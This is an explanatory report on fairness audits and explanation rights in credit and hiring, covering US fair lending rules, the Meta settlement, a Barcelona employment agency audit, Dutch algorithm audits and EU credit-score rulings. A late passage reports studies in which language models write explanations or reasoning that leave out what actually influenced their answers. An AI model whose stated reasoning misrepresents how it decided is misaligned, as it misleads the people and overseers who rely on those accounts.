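Lenders did this work more from fear of examiners than from fear of lawsuits. The lawyer whose institution compared default rates said that without the legal risk, "we wouldn't even do this review", and that the firm searched for alternative models, and documented the searches, chiefly to avoid an unpleasant examination. Every participant from a regulated lender described a team responsible for fair lending, which is not true of unregulated technology companies. The claims about motive rest on what participants believed, and the study did not compare lenders with and without supervision, but participants had little reason to understate their employers' goodwill.

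But the fair lending team could only advise business executives, who decided whether to adopt a less discriminatory model and could accept the legal risk of keeping the original. Much of the team's work was writing memos to justify disparities to the regulator. One bank lawyer's firm often skipped statistical testing for models that used ordinary credit data, because the lawyer expected to be able to defend them as common practice.

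Lenders also kept demographic data away from the people who built the models, fearing that using race during development, even to reduce a disparity, would count as disparate treatment. A separate team tested the finished model. If it failed, some firms told the modellers only that they had to change it. One engineer left a job partly because of this arrangement.

Some firms had begun to relax slightly the separation between modellers and demographic data. At one, modellers could run an automatic tool that estimated a model's bias without showing them anyone's race. The firm limited the number of runs because a modeller who tried 150 versions could work out the demographic information indirectly. Elsewhere, engineers trained many models without demographic data and used the data only to choose among them. Lenders mostly avoided methods that use race during training, although researchers generally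 consider those methods more effective. Black and colleagues dispute the view that the law prohibits them, but no regulator had clearly approved them.

Several participants wanted the CFPB to settle the argument over lost accuracy by specifying how much loss lenders should accept. In the invented example, an official tolerance of two points would have obliged both lenders to consider Model B seriously. But the lack of detailed guidance also left firms free to choose their own search methods. If the CFPB had prescribed drop-one analysis, the firms that searched most thoroughly might have had no reason to try anything better.

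### Numerical limits in the Meta settlement

The US Justice Department set numerical targets in a case about housing advertisements. In June 2022 it sued Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, under the Fair Housing Act and announced a settlement the same day. It alleged that Meta's algorithms relied partly on characteristics such as race and sex to choose which users saw housing advertisements. Meta paid $115,054, the largest penalty the Act allowed, and agreed to build a system to reduce disparities in who saw these advertisements.

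The system compares an advertisement's eligible audience, roughly the users who fit the advertiser's targeting choices, with the audience that sees it. In January 2023 the department announced that, by the end of that year, the two audiences could differ by no more than 10% by sex for 91.7% of the housing advertisements covered, and by no more than 10% by estimated race or ethnicity for 81.0%. If women make up half the eligible audience, an advertisement is within the limit when they receive 42% of the views, a difference of eight points, but not when they receive 38%, a difference of 12.

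Guidehouse, a consulting firm, independently checked Meta's compliance with the settlement, which provided for court oversight until June 2026. Unlike Meta, which had a public target, lenders had no fixed target and no published result.

The targets measure only part of what a home seeker would care about, since Meta could meet them while showing an advertisement to half as many people in every group. They also start from the audience the advertiser chose, so they cannot reveal bias in that choice. A similar limit would be harder to impose on loans, because showing an advertisement to a different user costs little, but approving a different borrower can lead to a default, and US law lets lenders weigh that risk.

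### Why the CFPB removed disparate impact from Regulation B

Federal supervision weakened before the regulation changed. Black and colleagues cite a CFPB memo in which the agency said it would no longer pursue bias assessments based solely on statistical evidence, which in effect ended its reviews for disparate impact. This needed no legislative vote, because a programme that depends on examiners' discretion can shrink as soon as their superiors' priorities change.

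An executive order of April 2025 then directed federal agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The CFPB proposed its rule that November and published the final version on 22 April 2026. Since 21 July, Regulation B has stated that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise the "effects test", its term for disparate impact. The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit and restricts special lending programmes for disadvantaged groups. HousingWire reported that the CFPB estimates the rule affects about 12,000 banks and other deposit-taking institutions and 482,000 other lenders.

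In *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the CFPB argues mainly from the statute's wording. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that anti-discrimination laws cover disparate impact when their text refers to the consequences of actions and not just to motives, provided this fits the law's purpose. It found such wording in the Fair Housing Act, which makes it illegal to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race. The credit statute forbids lenders to "discriminate" against an applicant "on the basis of" a protected characteristic, and the CFPB reads this as banning only intentional discrimination.

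The agency also feared that disparate-impact liability would push lenders to consider race to protect themselves, and would deter them from trying cheaper or newer methods. The interviews offer limited support for the first fear. Some lenders did use group outcomes to choose between finished models, but many worked hard to keep race away from the people building them. The second fear is more plausible for firms that avoided new methods without a regulator's approval, although those firms often worried about liability for disparate treatment, which the rule leaves in place.

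The CFPB received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. Critics cited a Senate report on the 1976 version of the Act as evidence of what Congress intended. The report said courts and agencies were "free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices" and named the leading employment case on disparate impact as a guide. Regulators had followed that reading for almost fifty years. The CFPB replied that such a report cannot add wording that the statute lacks.

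Other critics argued that disparate impact matters more as lenders adopt artificial intelligence. A complex model can disadvantage a group without anyone intending it, and a ban on intentional discrimination may not cover that harm. The CFPB answered that policy cannot override the law, which is a fair reply only if it reads the law correctly.

The Supreme Court has never decided whether the credit statute covers disparate impact. Black and colleagues write that courts have consistently found that it does, while the CFPB maintains that no court has specifically held on the question. Since a 2024 Supreme Court ruling, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's interpretation of a statute. One industry group therefore asked the CFPB to delete the old wording without adding a statement of its own.

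Two lawsuits now challenge the rule. Two non-profit organisations, the National Fair Housing Alliance and Rise Economy, filed the first in Washington on 27 May with two companies, BLDS and SolasAI. BLDS sells statistical analysis to lenders and others, and SolasAI develops software, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy Groups and Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* (2026). Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026) reported a further claim that the rule is invalid because of how the CFPB's acting director was appointed.

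The plaintiffs did not ask the judge to suspend the rule while the case proceeds. Written arguments are due to continue until 12 January 2027. In a later article, Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) expects the case to reach the Supreme Court and says the conservative majority there may well side with the agency. The National Urban League, a civil rights organisation, and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second case in Boston's federal court on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

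### What still applies to lenders

Disparate treatment remains illegal under both federal statutes, so lenders still have reason to check whether variables act as proxies for protected traits. They have less reason to measure disparities or search for alternative models, at least for credit unrelated to housing, such as credit cards and car loans.

For mortgages, the Supreme Court's 2015 ruling still allows disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. In January 2026, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed deleting its rules on how to judge such claims, and the proposal was still pending in August (HUD, 2026). Deleting the rules would leave the courts to decide what the Act requires, but would not overturn the 2015 ruling.

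State law fills some of the gap. According to the *September White Paper* (2026) from AFSA, a lenders' trade association, Illinois and New Jersey have moved to preserve or strengthen disparate-impact liability in lending, a similar effort in Delaware stalled, and New York has reminded lenders that its own fair lending law still applies. In September, fourteen state attorneys general said they would continue to enforce federal and state civil rights protections, including in lending (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). A national lender may therefore still find it simplest to test one model for every state.

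The April 2025 executive order also directed the administration to determine whether federal law overrides state rules that impose disparate-impact liability, as Mondaq's *NYDFS Says Disparate Impact Remains in Effect* describes.

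## A fairness audit of a public employment agency

Barcelona Activa, the economic development agency of Barcelona's city council, finds candidates for employers with vacancies. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) tested five years of the agency's records for disparities by sex, age and country of origin. The audit covered the decisions staff made around the software as well as the software's output, whereas New York's audits cover only a hiring tool's output.

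The audit began as research rather than as a legal requirement. It was part of FINDHR, an EU-funded project on discrimination in automated recruitment. CORDIS's *Fairness and Intersectional Non-Discrimination in Human Recommendation* lists Galdón-Clavell's auditing firm, Eticas, among the project's partners. A researcher at Pompeu Fabra University arranged the collaboration with the agency. EU funding made Eticas less dependent on the agency, but its access still depended on the agency's goodwill. The funding terms limited the audit to bias and fairness, so Eticas did not assess privacy, which it had identified as a possible risk.

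### From vacancy to shortlist

The agency's process has seven stages. An employer submits a vacancy, and the agency assigns it to an analyst, who turns the employer's requirements into filters and keywords. The analyst then searches TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform, which returns a ranked set of profiles. The analyst draws up a shortlist from these, and the employer interviews candidates and decides whom to hire.

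TalentClue's owner did not tell the agency or the auditors how the platform matches and ranks candidates. The platform lets analysts filter by sex and age, but nobody recorded whether they did. The agency also kept no record of the keywords analysts chose, the candidates the search left out or the reasons for a shortlist.

The auditors had about 497,000 entries from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing one candidate with one vacancy. The entries covered gender, age, country of origin, education, sector, salary band, type of contract and how far the candidate got, but not skills or work experience. Gender was missing from 24% of entries and country of origin from 14.5%.

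With these records, Galdón-Clavell could measure who was in the pool, who reached a shortlist and, less reliably, who was hired. For the other stages, the audit describes risks but has no figures. Galdón-Clavell mainly used the impact ratio, calculated overall and separately by salary, sector, contract, education and age. Galdón-Clavell also compared the pool with a survey of Barcelona's labour force and tracked shortlisting from year to year.

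### What the records showed

Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the agency does not systematically collect results from employers, so this is one of the weaker findings in the audit. The shortlisting data are much more complete and show a gap in some kinds of job but not others.

| Type of vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
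|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| Salary €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

Women were also matched to vacancies with lower minimum salaries, on average €1,147 below those of the vacancies matched to men. Women were behind in 15 of 20 sectors, so the gap does not arise only because women and men work in different fields. In real estate and architecture, women were 27.0% of the matched candidates but 14.6% of those shortlisted.

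Galdón-Clavell argues that candidates' preferences cannot explain the full-time gap, because analysts choose whom to match with a vacancy. The data cannot rule out differences in experience as an explanation. Education may also play a part. Most graduates were women, and the agency shortlisted graduates about 40% less often than people who had finished only secondary school, perhaps because many vacancies were for entry-level work. The audit therefore shows that outcomes differed but, as Galdón-Clavell acknowledges, not whether the platform, the analysts or the make-up of the candidate pool caused the difference.

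Some of the more striking results are weakly supported. People aged 55 and over make up 15.6% of the city's labour force, yet the data contain none, even among registered candidates. An exact zero looks more like the result of an age cutoff in the registration system or the dataset than of many analysts' choices. The agency shortlisted non-binary candidates at less than a third of the men's rate and forwarded none to employers. But there were only 285 of them, and if the agency forwarded them at the same rate as Spanish candidates, about 0.5%, it would still forward none almost a quarter of the time. For candidates from outside the EU, the paper gives a group size of 242 and a forwarding rate of 0.077%, which would be a fifth of a person, so at least one of the two numbers must be wrong or refer to something else.

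The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates narrowed from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. The overall shortlisting rate also fell, from about 18% to 9%, which by itself would shrink the gap in points. But the ratio between the two rates also rose, from roughly 0.7 to almost 0.9. Galdón-Clavell concludes that agencies should monitor fairness continuously, since an audit of either year alone would have missed the trend. The evidence supports this, though the recommendation would also bring work to firms like Eticas.

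The paper's criticism of New York's law is overstated. Galdón-Clavell writes that the kind of audit New York requires would have found this system non-discriminatory, because overall hiring was balanced. But New York's auditors compare the candidates a tool advances, not the people employers hire. Their method would have produced a ratio well below 0.8 for shortlisting in 2017, though it would not have shown that the gap was concentrated in full-time and better-paid work.

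### Measures that depend on who was qualified

Unlike the impact ratio, some measures of fairness depend on whether the selections were right, so an auditor has to know who was actually qualified. Three are common:

- The true-positive rate, also called recall, is the share of qualified people whom the tool selects.
- The false-positive rate is the share of unqualified people whom it selects.
- Precision is the share of selected people who are qualified.

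The dispute over ProPublica's findings was about the last two measures. Making all three equal across groups is usually impossible. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply. In group A, 50 are qualified, and in group B, 20 are. The tool has 80% recall and 80% precision in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified people selected | 40 of 50 | 16 of 20 |
| Unqualified people selected | 10 of 50 | 4 of 80 |
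| True-positive rate | 80% | 80% |
| Precision | 40/50 = 80% | 16/20 = 80% |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 5% |
| Selection rate | 50% | 20% |

At 80% precision, the tool makes one wrong selection for every four right ones. Group A has more qualified people, so it has more right selections and more wrong ones, and it has fewer unqualified people to spread the wrong ones over. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) credits the general formula to the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova. If p is the share of a group that is qualified, then

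false-positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × true-positive rate

This gives 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 for group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05 for group B. When p differs between groups, all three measures can match only if the tool makes no mistakes.

An auditor who wants equal false-positive rates therefore has to accept unequal precision or recall. Raising group B's rate to 20% would increase the number of unqualified people selected from it from four to 16, and if recall stayed the same, the group's precision would drop to 50%. Lowering group A's rate to 5% while keeping its precision at 80% would cut its recall from 80% to 20%, so the tool would reject 40 of the group's 50 qualified people. *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) advises practitioners who want to equalise both recall and precision to first weigh the difference in false-positive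 rates that this would cause.

The right fairness measure depends partly on what happens to the people selected. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests equal false-positive rates for decisions to detain people, because each false positive is someone locked up who would not have offended. For a screening test that only leads to a second look, it suggests that missed cases may matter more. By the same reasoning, the worst error for a job applicant is to be qualified and overlooked, which favours comparing true-positive rates, while an employer who pays for interviews may care more about precision. However, *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), a philosophical paper, argues against using equal false-positive rates as a measure of fairness at all.

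Discrimination law rarely settles whether a tool is fair. The four-fifths rule compares selection rates, and the tool in the example fails it with an impact ratio of 0.4, although its recall and precision are the same for both groups. Galdón-Clavell notes that neither EU nor Spanish law sets a numerical threshold like four-fifths. Two auditors can therefore reach opposite verdicts without misstating the law. Using a different cutoff for each group can equalise error rates, but it may count as disparate treatment.

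This choice never arose in Barcelona, because Galdón-Clavell had no data on qualifications and so could not calculate any of the three measures. Better records would solve only part of the problem. Employers learn only how well the people they hire perform, so nobody knows how many rejected candidates would have done the job well. An auditor could ask experts to rate these candidates' CVs, but the experts may share the biases the audit is meant to detect.

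### What the agency had to do

Spanish and EU equality law already prohibited the agency from discriminating, but Galdón-Clavell cites no law that required the agency to commission an audit or act on the results. The EU AI Act's rules for hiring systems do not apply until December 2027.

*Applied and Filtered* describes no changes by the agency. Barcelona Activa's later protocol for employers, *Servicio de Gestión del Talento* (2025), requires them to report the result of each selection, and those that don't may be barred from posting new vacancies for three months. These reports could supply the hiring data the audit lacked. The protocol does not mention the audit, so the agency may have had other reasons for the rule.

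The city council, Ayuntamiento de Barcelona, has also taken up the problem of opaque suppliers. Its guide to introducing algorithmic systems, *Definición de metodologías de trabajo y protocolos* (2023), has sections on data rights and transparency in procurement. The guide came out after the period the audit covers.

### The Netherlands Court of Audit and nine government algorithms

A national audit office can audit an agency that has not volunteered. The Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) is an independent state body that examines the government's spending and performance and reports to parliament.

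The Court began examining algorithms when the public was alarmed about them. Until July 2020, the Dutch benefits office used a model that took account of nationality when selecting applications for staff to check by hand, which the data protection authority found discriminatory. The government had no common list of basic requirements for algorithms, so the Court drew one up in 2021 in consultation with government organisations. The list covered governance, the model and its data, privacy, and IT security, and included ethical questions in all four areas.

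In May 2022 the Court published the results of applying this list to nine algorithms, each from a different organisation. It chose algorithms that were in use, had a large effect on people or businesses, and seemed likely to have problems (Algemene Rekenkamer, *Algoritmes getoetst*, 2022). The results are therefore weak evidence about government algorithms in general.

The Court asked each organisation to explain and document how it controlled every risk on the list. At least two auditors judged whether each control was effective, partly effective or ineffective, and then rated the remaining risk as low, medium or high. An ineffective control meant a high rating unless the context or another safeguard reduced the risk. One high rating on an important point was enough to fail the audit.

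Three of the nine algorithms passed: a decision tree for assessing drivers' medical fitness, a system that matches traffic fines to names and addresses, and one that alerts municipalities to possible errors in welfare payments. All three were technically simple. Three others, which handled housing benefit, state pensions and pandemic aid for businesses, failed mainly on IT security, because the organisations could not show that only the right staff had access to the algorithm and its data.

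The remaining three each had several faults. The agency responsible for identity documents had bought software to judge passport photographs, but its contract lacked clear terms about the algorithm. The agency did not know which variables the software used, so it could not check whether the software rejected some nationalities' photographs more often. Barcelona Activa had much the same problem with TalentClue. The police used past crime data to predict where and when incidents were likely, without checking for bias, although heavier policing of some neighbourhoods in the past could have distorted the data. The third, a justice ministry system, checked whether a foreign national was already registered in the country.

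The Court saw the models but, unlike Galdón-Clavell, did not measure their outcomes for different groups. It reported that most of the organisations had not measured them either, and that it could not rule out bias in some of the algorithms. A pass therefore meant that an organisation appeared from its documents and interviews to have its risks under control, not that anyone had shown its decisions to be fair. However, the Court could trace faults to a missing contract term or check, which somebody can fix, whereas the Barcelona data showed a disparity but not its cause.

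The Court can only make recommendations. The state secretary for digitalisation asked officials in each department whether the six failing algorithms could stay in use during repairs, and accepted their assurances that the algorithms could. Several organisations disputed the findings, and the Court called the responses of the police and the migration department worrying. It also warned that switching an algorithm off has drawbacks, such as more manual work and fewer warnings of misuse.

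Szabó (2025) told parliament in *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* that the Court (Algemene Rekenkamer) examined three algorithms a year as part of its annual audit of the government. In the 2026 round, the Court's report on the justice ministry covered a police system called iTrechter.

Three a year is few compared with the number in use or development. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) counted 433 past and present AI systems at 70 organisations. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of these systems, and only 5% appeared in the public register of algorithms. The Court also saw an incentive for organisations to classify their own systems as low risk. The police, whose crime forecasts had failed the 2022 review, had 23 systems in use, according to NL Times' *Government organizations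 use at least 120 AI systems; risks often unclear* (2024).

Another Dutch review had a quicker effect. DutchNews.nl (2026) reported in February that government inspectors, separate from the Court, had found errors in the algorithms that probation officers used to predict reoffending. The algorithms relied on old data about Swedish prisoners and in most cases underestimated the risk, especially for drug users and people with serious psychological problems. The probation service stopped using them.

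## The European court ruling on explaining a credit score

A fairness audit compares groups, so a rejected applicant cannot learn from it why their own application failed. In the European Union, the GDPR gives people a right to that information in some cases, but it was long unclear how much a company had to reveal. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), answered part of the question on 27 February 2025, in a case about a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month.

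### When the GDPR gives a right to an explanation

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Companies may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises them, or if the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A pending EU proposal to amend the GDPR, part of the Digital Omnibus package, would change the rules on when companies may make such decisions.

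Article 15 lets people ask an organisation what personal data it holds about them. Under paragraph 1(h), they can also ask whether it makes automated decisions of the kind Article 22 covers. If it does, it must give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" and describe the likely consequences for them.

Credit agencies could argue that neither rule applied to them, because they only calculate the score and the lender decides what to do with it. The lender often doesn't know how the agency calculated the score, so an applicant could ask both companies and get no explanation from either.

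The CJEU dealt with this problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case referred by a court in Wiesbaden about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. As Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains, the Court held that SCHUFA itself makes an automated decision when it generates a score and a lender "draws strongly" on that score. The Court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle that applies even if nobody invokes it.

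According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of lending practice, in which a poor score almost always led to a refusal. It did not find that lenders always depend on scores this heavily. National courts have to decide case by case whether a lender does, and they have since disagreed about what an applicant must show.

### The refused phone contract

An Austrian mobile operator refused a contract to a customer, called CK in the court papers, because an automated credit assessment indicated that CK could not be trusted to pay €10 a month. The assessment came from a credit agency now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic behind the assessment. The agency went to court, arguing that its method was a trade secret and that it had already told CK enough.

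In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled against the agency. The agency had told CK little except that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the court found that this did not allow CK to understand how the agency had arrived at the score. The ruling became final, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, refused to act because it considered that the agency had met its obligations. The agency had disclosed nothing further since the ruling.

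CK then asked the Vienna Administrative Court to enforce the ruling, and the court appointed an expert to determine what the agency had to disclose. The expert said this included CK's personal data, the mathematical formula, the value CK had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to provide a list of scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check this information.

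The information the agency gave CK, including a score, showed very good credit standing, yet the refusal rested on a profile in which CK appeared unable to afford €10 a month. The Vienna court pointed out that if people could not verify an explanation, any company could supply a false one. In 2022 it referred the case to the CJEU.

### What the Court decided

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that a person subject to an automated decision can require the organisation responsible to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their personal data to reach the decision. The explanation must give the relevant information in a concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form. It must let the person understand which of their data the organisation used, however complicated the calculation was.

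Neither a complex formula or algorithm nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. For credit profiles, the Court suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient for the agency to tell CK how much the result would have changed if CK's personal data had been different. This suggestion appears in the Court's reasoning, not its formal answer, and leaves national judges free to accept other kinds of explanation.

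Under the ruling, a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the applicant may see. Austrian law had, as a rule, denied access whenever it would endanger a trade secret. The Court held that EU law does not allow this, because a member state cannot decide the outcome of that weighing in advance.

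The Court told the agency to explain how it had reached the profile behind the refusal, and why that profile differed from the favourable result it had given CK. The Court did not adopt the expert's list or say how CK, or anyone else, should check that the new explanation was true.

The CJEU interprets EU law and leaves the national court to decide the dispute. Its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says the interpretation also binds other national courts that face a similar issue. According to CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking and financial law, the ruling may guide courts on the separate right to an explanation in the EU AI Act.

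### Two true explanations of one refusal

A statement of which changes in a person's data would have changed the decision is called a counterfactual explanation. Suppose an agency calculates its score as

score = 40 + 3 × years at address + 2 × monthly income in thousands of euros − 15 × missed payments

and a phone company accepts anyone who scores at least 50. An applicant who has lived at the same address for two years, earns €3,000 a month and has missed one payment scores 40 + 6 + 6 − 15 = 37, which is 13 points short. Several changes would have produced a pass.

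| Change in the applicant's data | New score | What the applicant could do about it |
|---|---|---|
| No missed payment | 52 | Dispute the record, if it is wrong |
| Seven years at the address | 52 | Stay there for five more years |
| Monthly income of €9,500 | 50 | More than triple their income |
| Four years at the address and monthly income of €6,500 | 50 | Stay two more years and more than double their income |

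Every row is true of this formula, but some are more useful to the applicant than others. If the missed payment is a mistake in the records, an applicant who is told about it can have it corrected and apply again. An applicant told only about the address will probably conclude that they can do nothing for five years. The agency chooses which explanation to send, and it may prefer the one less likely to lead to a dispute.

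The GDPR contains no rule for choosing between these counterfactuals. The CJEU said the purpose of the explanation is to enable people to contest the decision, which is a reason to mention the missed payment first, but it did not require companies to pick the counterfactual that best serves this purpose. Article 15 separately entitles the applicant to see their personal data, so they could find the mistaken entry themselves, but they would still have to realise how much it mattered.

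A counterfactual also describes a past decision and does not guarantee the outcome of the next one. If the agency changes its formula in the meantime, the applicant could wait five years and fail again.

### How an auditor could test an explanation

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes how the model reached its result. A letter explaining a credit score can be clear and plausible but unfaithful, for example if an employee wrote it by guessing what the model had considered.

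The most direct way to check a counterfactual is to make the change it describes in the applicant's data and run the model again. If the score with no missed payment comes back as 45, the explanation is false. This test needs only black-box access, but the auditor must use the version of the model that made the decision and the data as they stood at the time.

A counterfactual can pass this check and still mislead. Suppose the agency's real formula starts at 55 instead of 40 and deducts 15 points from anyone living in certain postcodes, including the applicant's. The applicant's score is still 37, and removing the missed payment or adding five years at the address still raises it to 52. Both explanations remain true, but neither reveals that the postcode lowered the score as much as the missed payment did. To find the postcode deduction, the auditor has to vary the inputs the explanations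 leave out and see whether the score changes.

An auditor can also recalculate the score by applying the procedure described in the explanation to the applicant's data, then compare the result with the score the agency sent to the phone company. In CK's case, comparing the two results was enough to expose a problem. One match proves little, because many formulas give 37 for a single applicant, so the Vienna expert asked for a year of other scores. A description that reproduces hundreds of scores is much less likely to be wrong. Those scores are other people's data, so under the CJEU's ruling the agency would have to submit them to an authority or court if it objected to CK seeing them.

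An applicant can rarely do any of this alone, since they have only one letter and no access to the model. Data protection authorities are better placed because the GDPR lets them obtain all the information they need from a company. But Data Protection Report, a blog on data protection law, questions whether authorities and courts have the technical expertise to assess that information. The GDPR requires no routine audit of explanations, so a false one may go unnoticed unless someone complains.

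### Explanations of models that nobody fully understands

A formula with three inputs is easy to explain. But according to Data Protection Report, it is unclear what companies must provide when even a model's developers do not fully understand how it reaches a decision, and explanations of such models may be only approximate.

One common way to explain a complex model's decision is to build a simple model that imitates it for people similar to the applicant, and then explain the simple model. The auditor can measure how often the two models agree on slightly altered versions of the applicant's data. Even if they agree on 95 of 100 versions, the five disagreements may include the change the applicant was told to make, so the auditor still has to run that change through the complex model.

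Data Protection Report cites research by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority in which participants who received more information about how a credit algorithm works showed worse judgement on average. This supports the CJEU's view that a full algorithm is a poor explanation. Companies therefore have to leave details out, and each omission makes it harder to tell whether the explanation is faithful.

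Language models can write a fluent explanation of any decision, including their own, but the explanation is another output, not a record of the model's calculations. Mayne and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, asked language models to make a prediction and then edit the input so that the prediction would change. The models usually succeeded, but with far larger edits than necessary. When asked for the smallest edit that would work, they typically made edits too small to change their predictions. A lender relying on such an explanation could wrongly tell the applicant above that three years at the address would have been enough.

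In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning leaves out things that influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint at one of the answers. When the hint changed the model's choice, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Newer models may do better, and neither experiment involved real credit decisions. Still, a lender that used a language model to refuse credit and explain the refusals would need to test the explanations against the model's behaviour before claiming that they describe the procedure "actually applied".

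### How Austria has applied the ruling

Two weeks after the judgment, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the credit agencies' trade association. It warned that a general description of scoring would probably not be enough, that explanations had to address the individual case, and that it could fine companies that failed to comply. Companies that claimed information was a trade secret would have to show that information to the authority.

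An Austrian credit agency soon lost a case because it had not properly explained a credit score. An earlier order in the case, the Bundesverwaltungsgericht's (Federal Administrative Court's) *Beschluss 2024/7/1 W108 2230691-1* (2024), records that the agency disclosed some of its method during the proceedings. The agency said that income, payment behaviour and line of business mattered most, and that it assumed a higher risk of default for young people. It called the detailed calculation a trade secret. PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* reports that the agency never submitted the allegedly secret material, although the court repeatedly asked for it. In May 2025 the court gave the agency four weeks to provide a proper explanation.

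In September 2025 the authority decided a complaint against another agency, KSV1870, and an energy supplier. The privacy organisation noyb (2025) filed it for a customer whose online application the supplier had confirmed and then rejected about a minute later. According to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*, the authority reconstructed the process and found no human involvement. It prohibited KSV1870 from scoring this customer for automated decisions without consent. It accepted that the supplier needed an automated decision to enter into its contracts, but found that both companies had told the customer too little.

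Austria's highest administrative court has since made explanations harder to obtain. A mail-order company had looked up a man's credit score in 2019, and a lower court had ordered the credit agency to explain the score because such scores could lead to an automatic refusal of payment by instalments or invoice. On 11 June 2026, the highest court set that ruling aside (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2026). It held that the right to an explanation depends on an actual automated decision that significantly affected the person, not just the possibility of one, and that the lower court had not established that there was such a decision.

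This follows the wording of Article 15, which refers to the decisions covered by Article 22. But it is difficult in practice because applicants often don't know whether a score decided their case, which is one of the things they want to find out.

On the same day, the court ruled in another case that the general economic statistics an agency feeds into a score are not in themselves personal data, so people cannot demand them under the general right to see their data. PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules* notes that the court left open whether an agency might have to disclose them as part of an explanation.

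### How Germany has applied the ruling

German courts have disagreed about how to prove that a score was decisive. In *Endurteil v. 29.04.2025* (2025), the regional court LG Bayreuth required SCHUFA to explain which data affected a score, how, and with what weight, and held that trade secrets were no obstacle. According to PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*, the court presumed from SCHUFA's central role in the credit market that the score had been decisive, and awarded the claimant €3,000. SCHUFA said it would appeal.

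Higher regional courts in Nuremberg and Munich have rejected such a presumption and demanded specific proof. They point out that banks must by law also consider factors such as income and collateral. In *Kein Unterlassungsanspruch gegen automatisiertes Scoring* (2025), the Munich court (OLG München) found no grounds for an order against SCHUFA's scoring because the claimant had not shown that a decision rested decisively on the score. These cases mainly concern bans on scoring and compensation, but the right to an explanation also depends on whether the score was decisive. The CJEU may have to return to this question. *Vorabentscheidungsersuchen zum automatischen Scoring (Kreditwürdigkeitsprüfung)* (Kellner and Legath, 2025) reports a further request for a ruling on automated credit scoring.

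The original SCHUFA case went back to the court in Wiesbaden. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports that the claimant had applied for a loan of €5,000 in 2018. SCHUFA sent the lender a score of 85.96%, which the lender classed as "significantly increased to high risk", although SCHUFA's records contained no missed payments. In November 2025, the court held that SCHUFA had to explain that particular score. SCHUFA must rank the factors by their influence, say how changes in the data would have altered the score, and explain why 85.96% counted as high risk. It may keep its formulas and comparison groups secret. The court permitted an appeal against its ruling.

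This goes further than the CJEU's suggestion, because SCHUFA cannot choose one convenient counterfactual. A ranking still leaves some freedom, because the order can depend on what the applicant is compared with. In the invented formula, the missed payment is the only factor that subtracts points. But compared with somebody who has spent 12 years at one address, the applicant loses 30 points for a short stay and only 15 for the missed payment.

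Regulators can also punish companies that don't explain their automated decisions. In September 2025, Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 for answering people with standard phrases after automatically refusing their credit card applications, according to datenschutz notizen.

SCHUFA has since replaced its main score, which could draw on more than 250 factors, with a simpler one that awards points for 12 criteria. The points are published, so people can calculate their own score. The new score took effect on 17 March 2026, according to Huertas in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*. Consumers can now run the auditor's test themselves by changing one criterion and seeing how the score changes.

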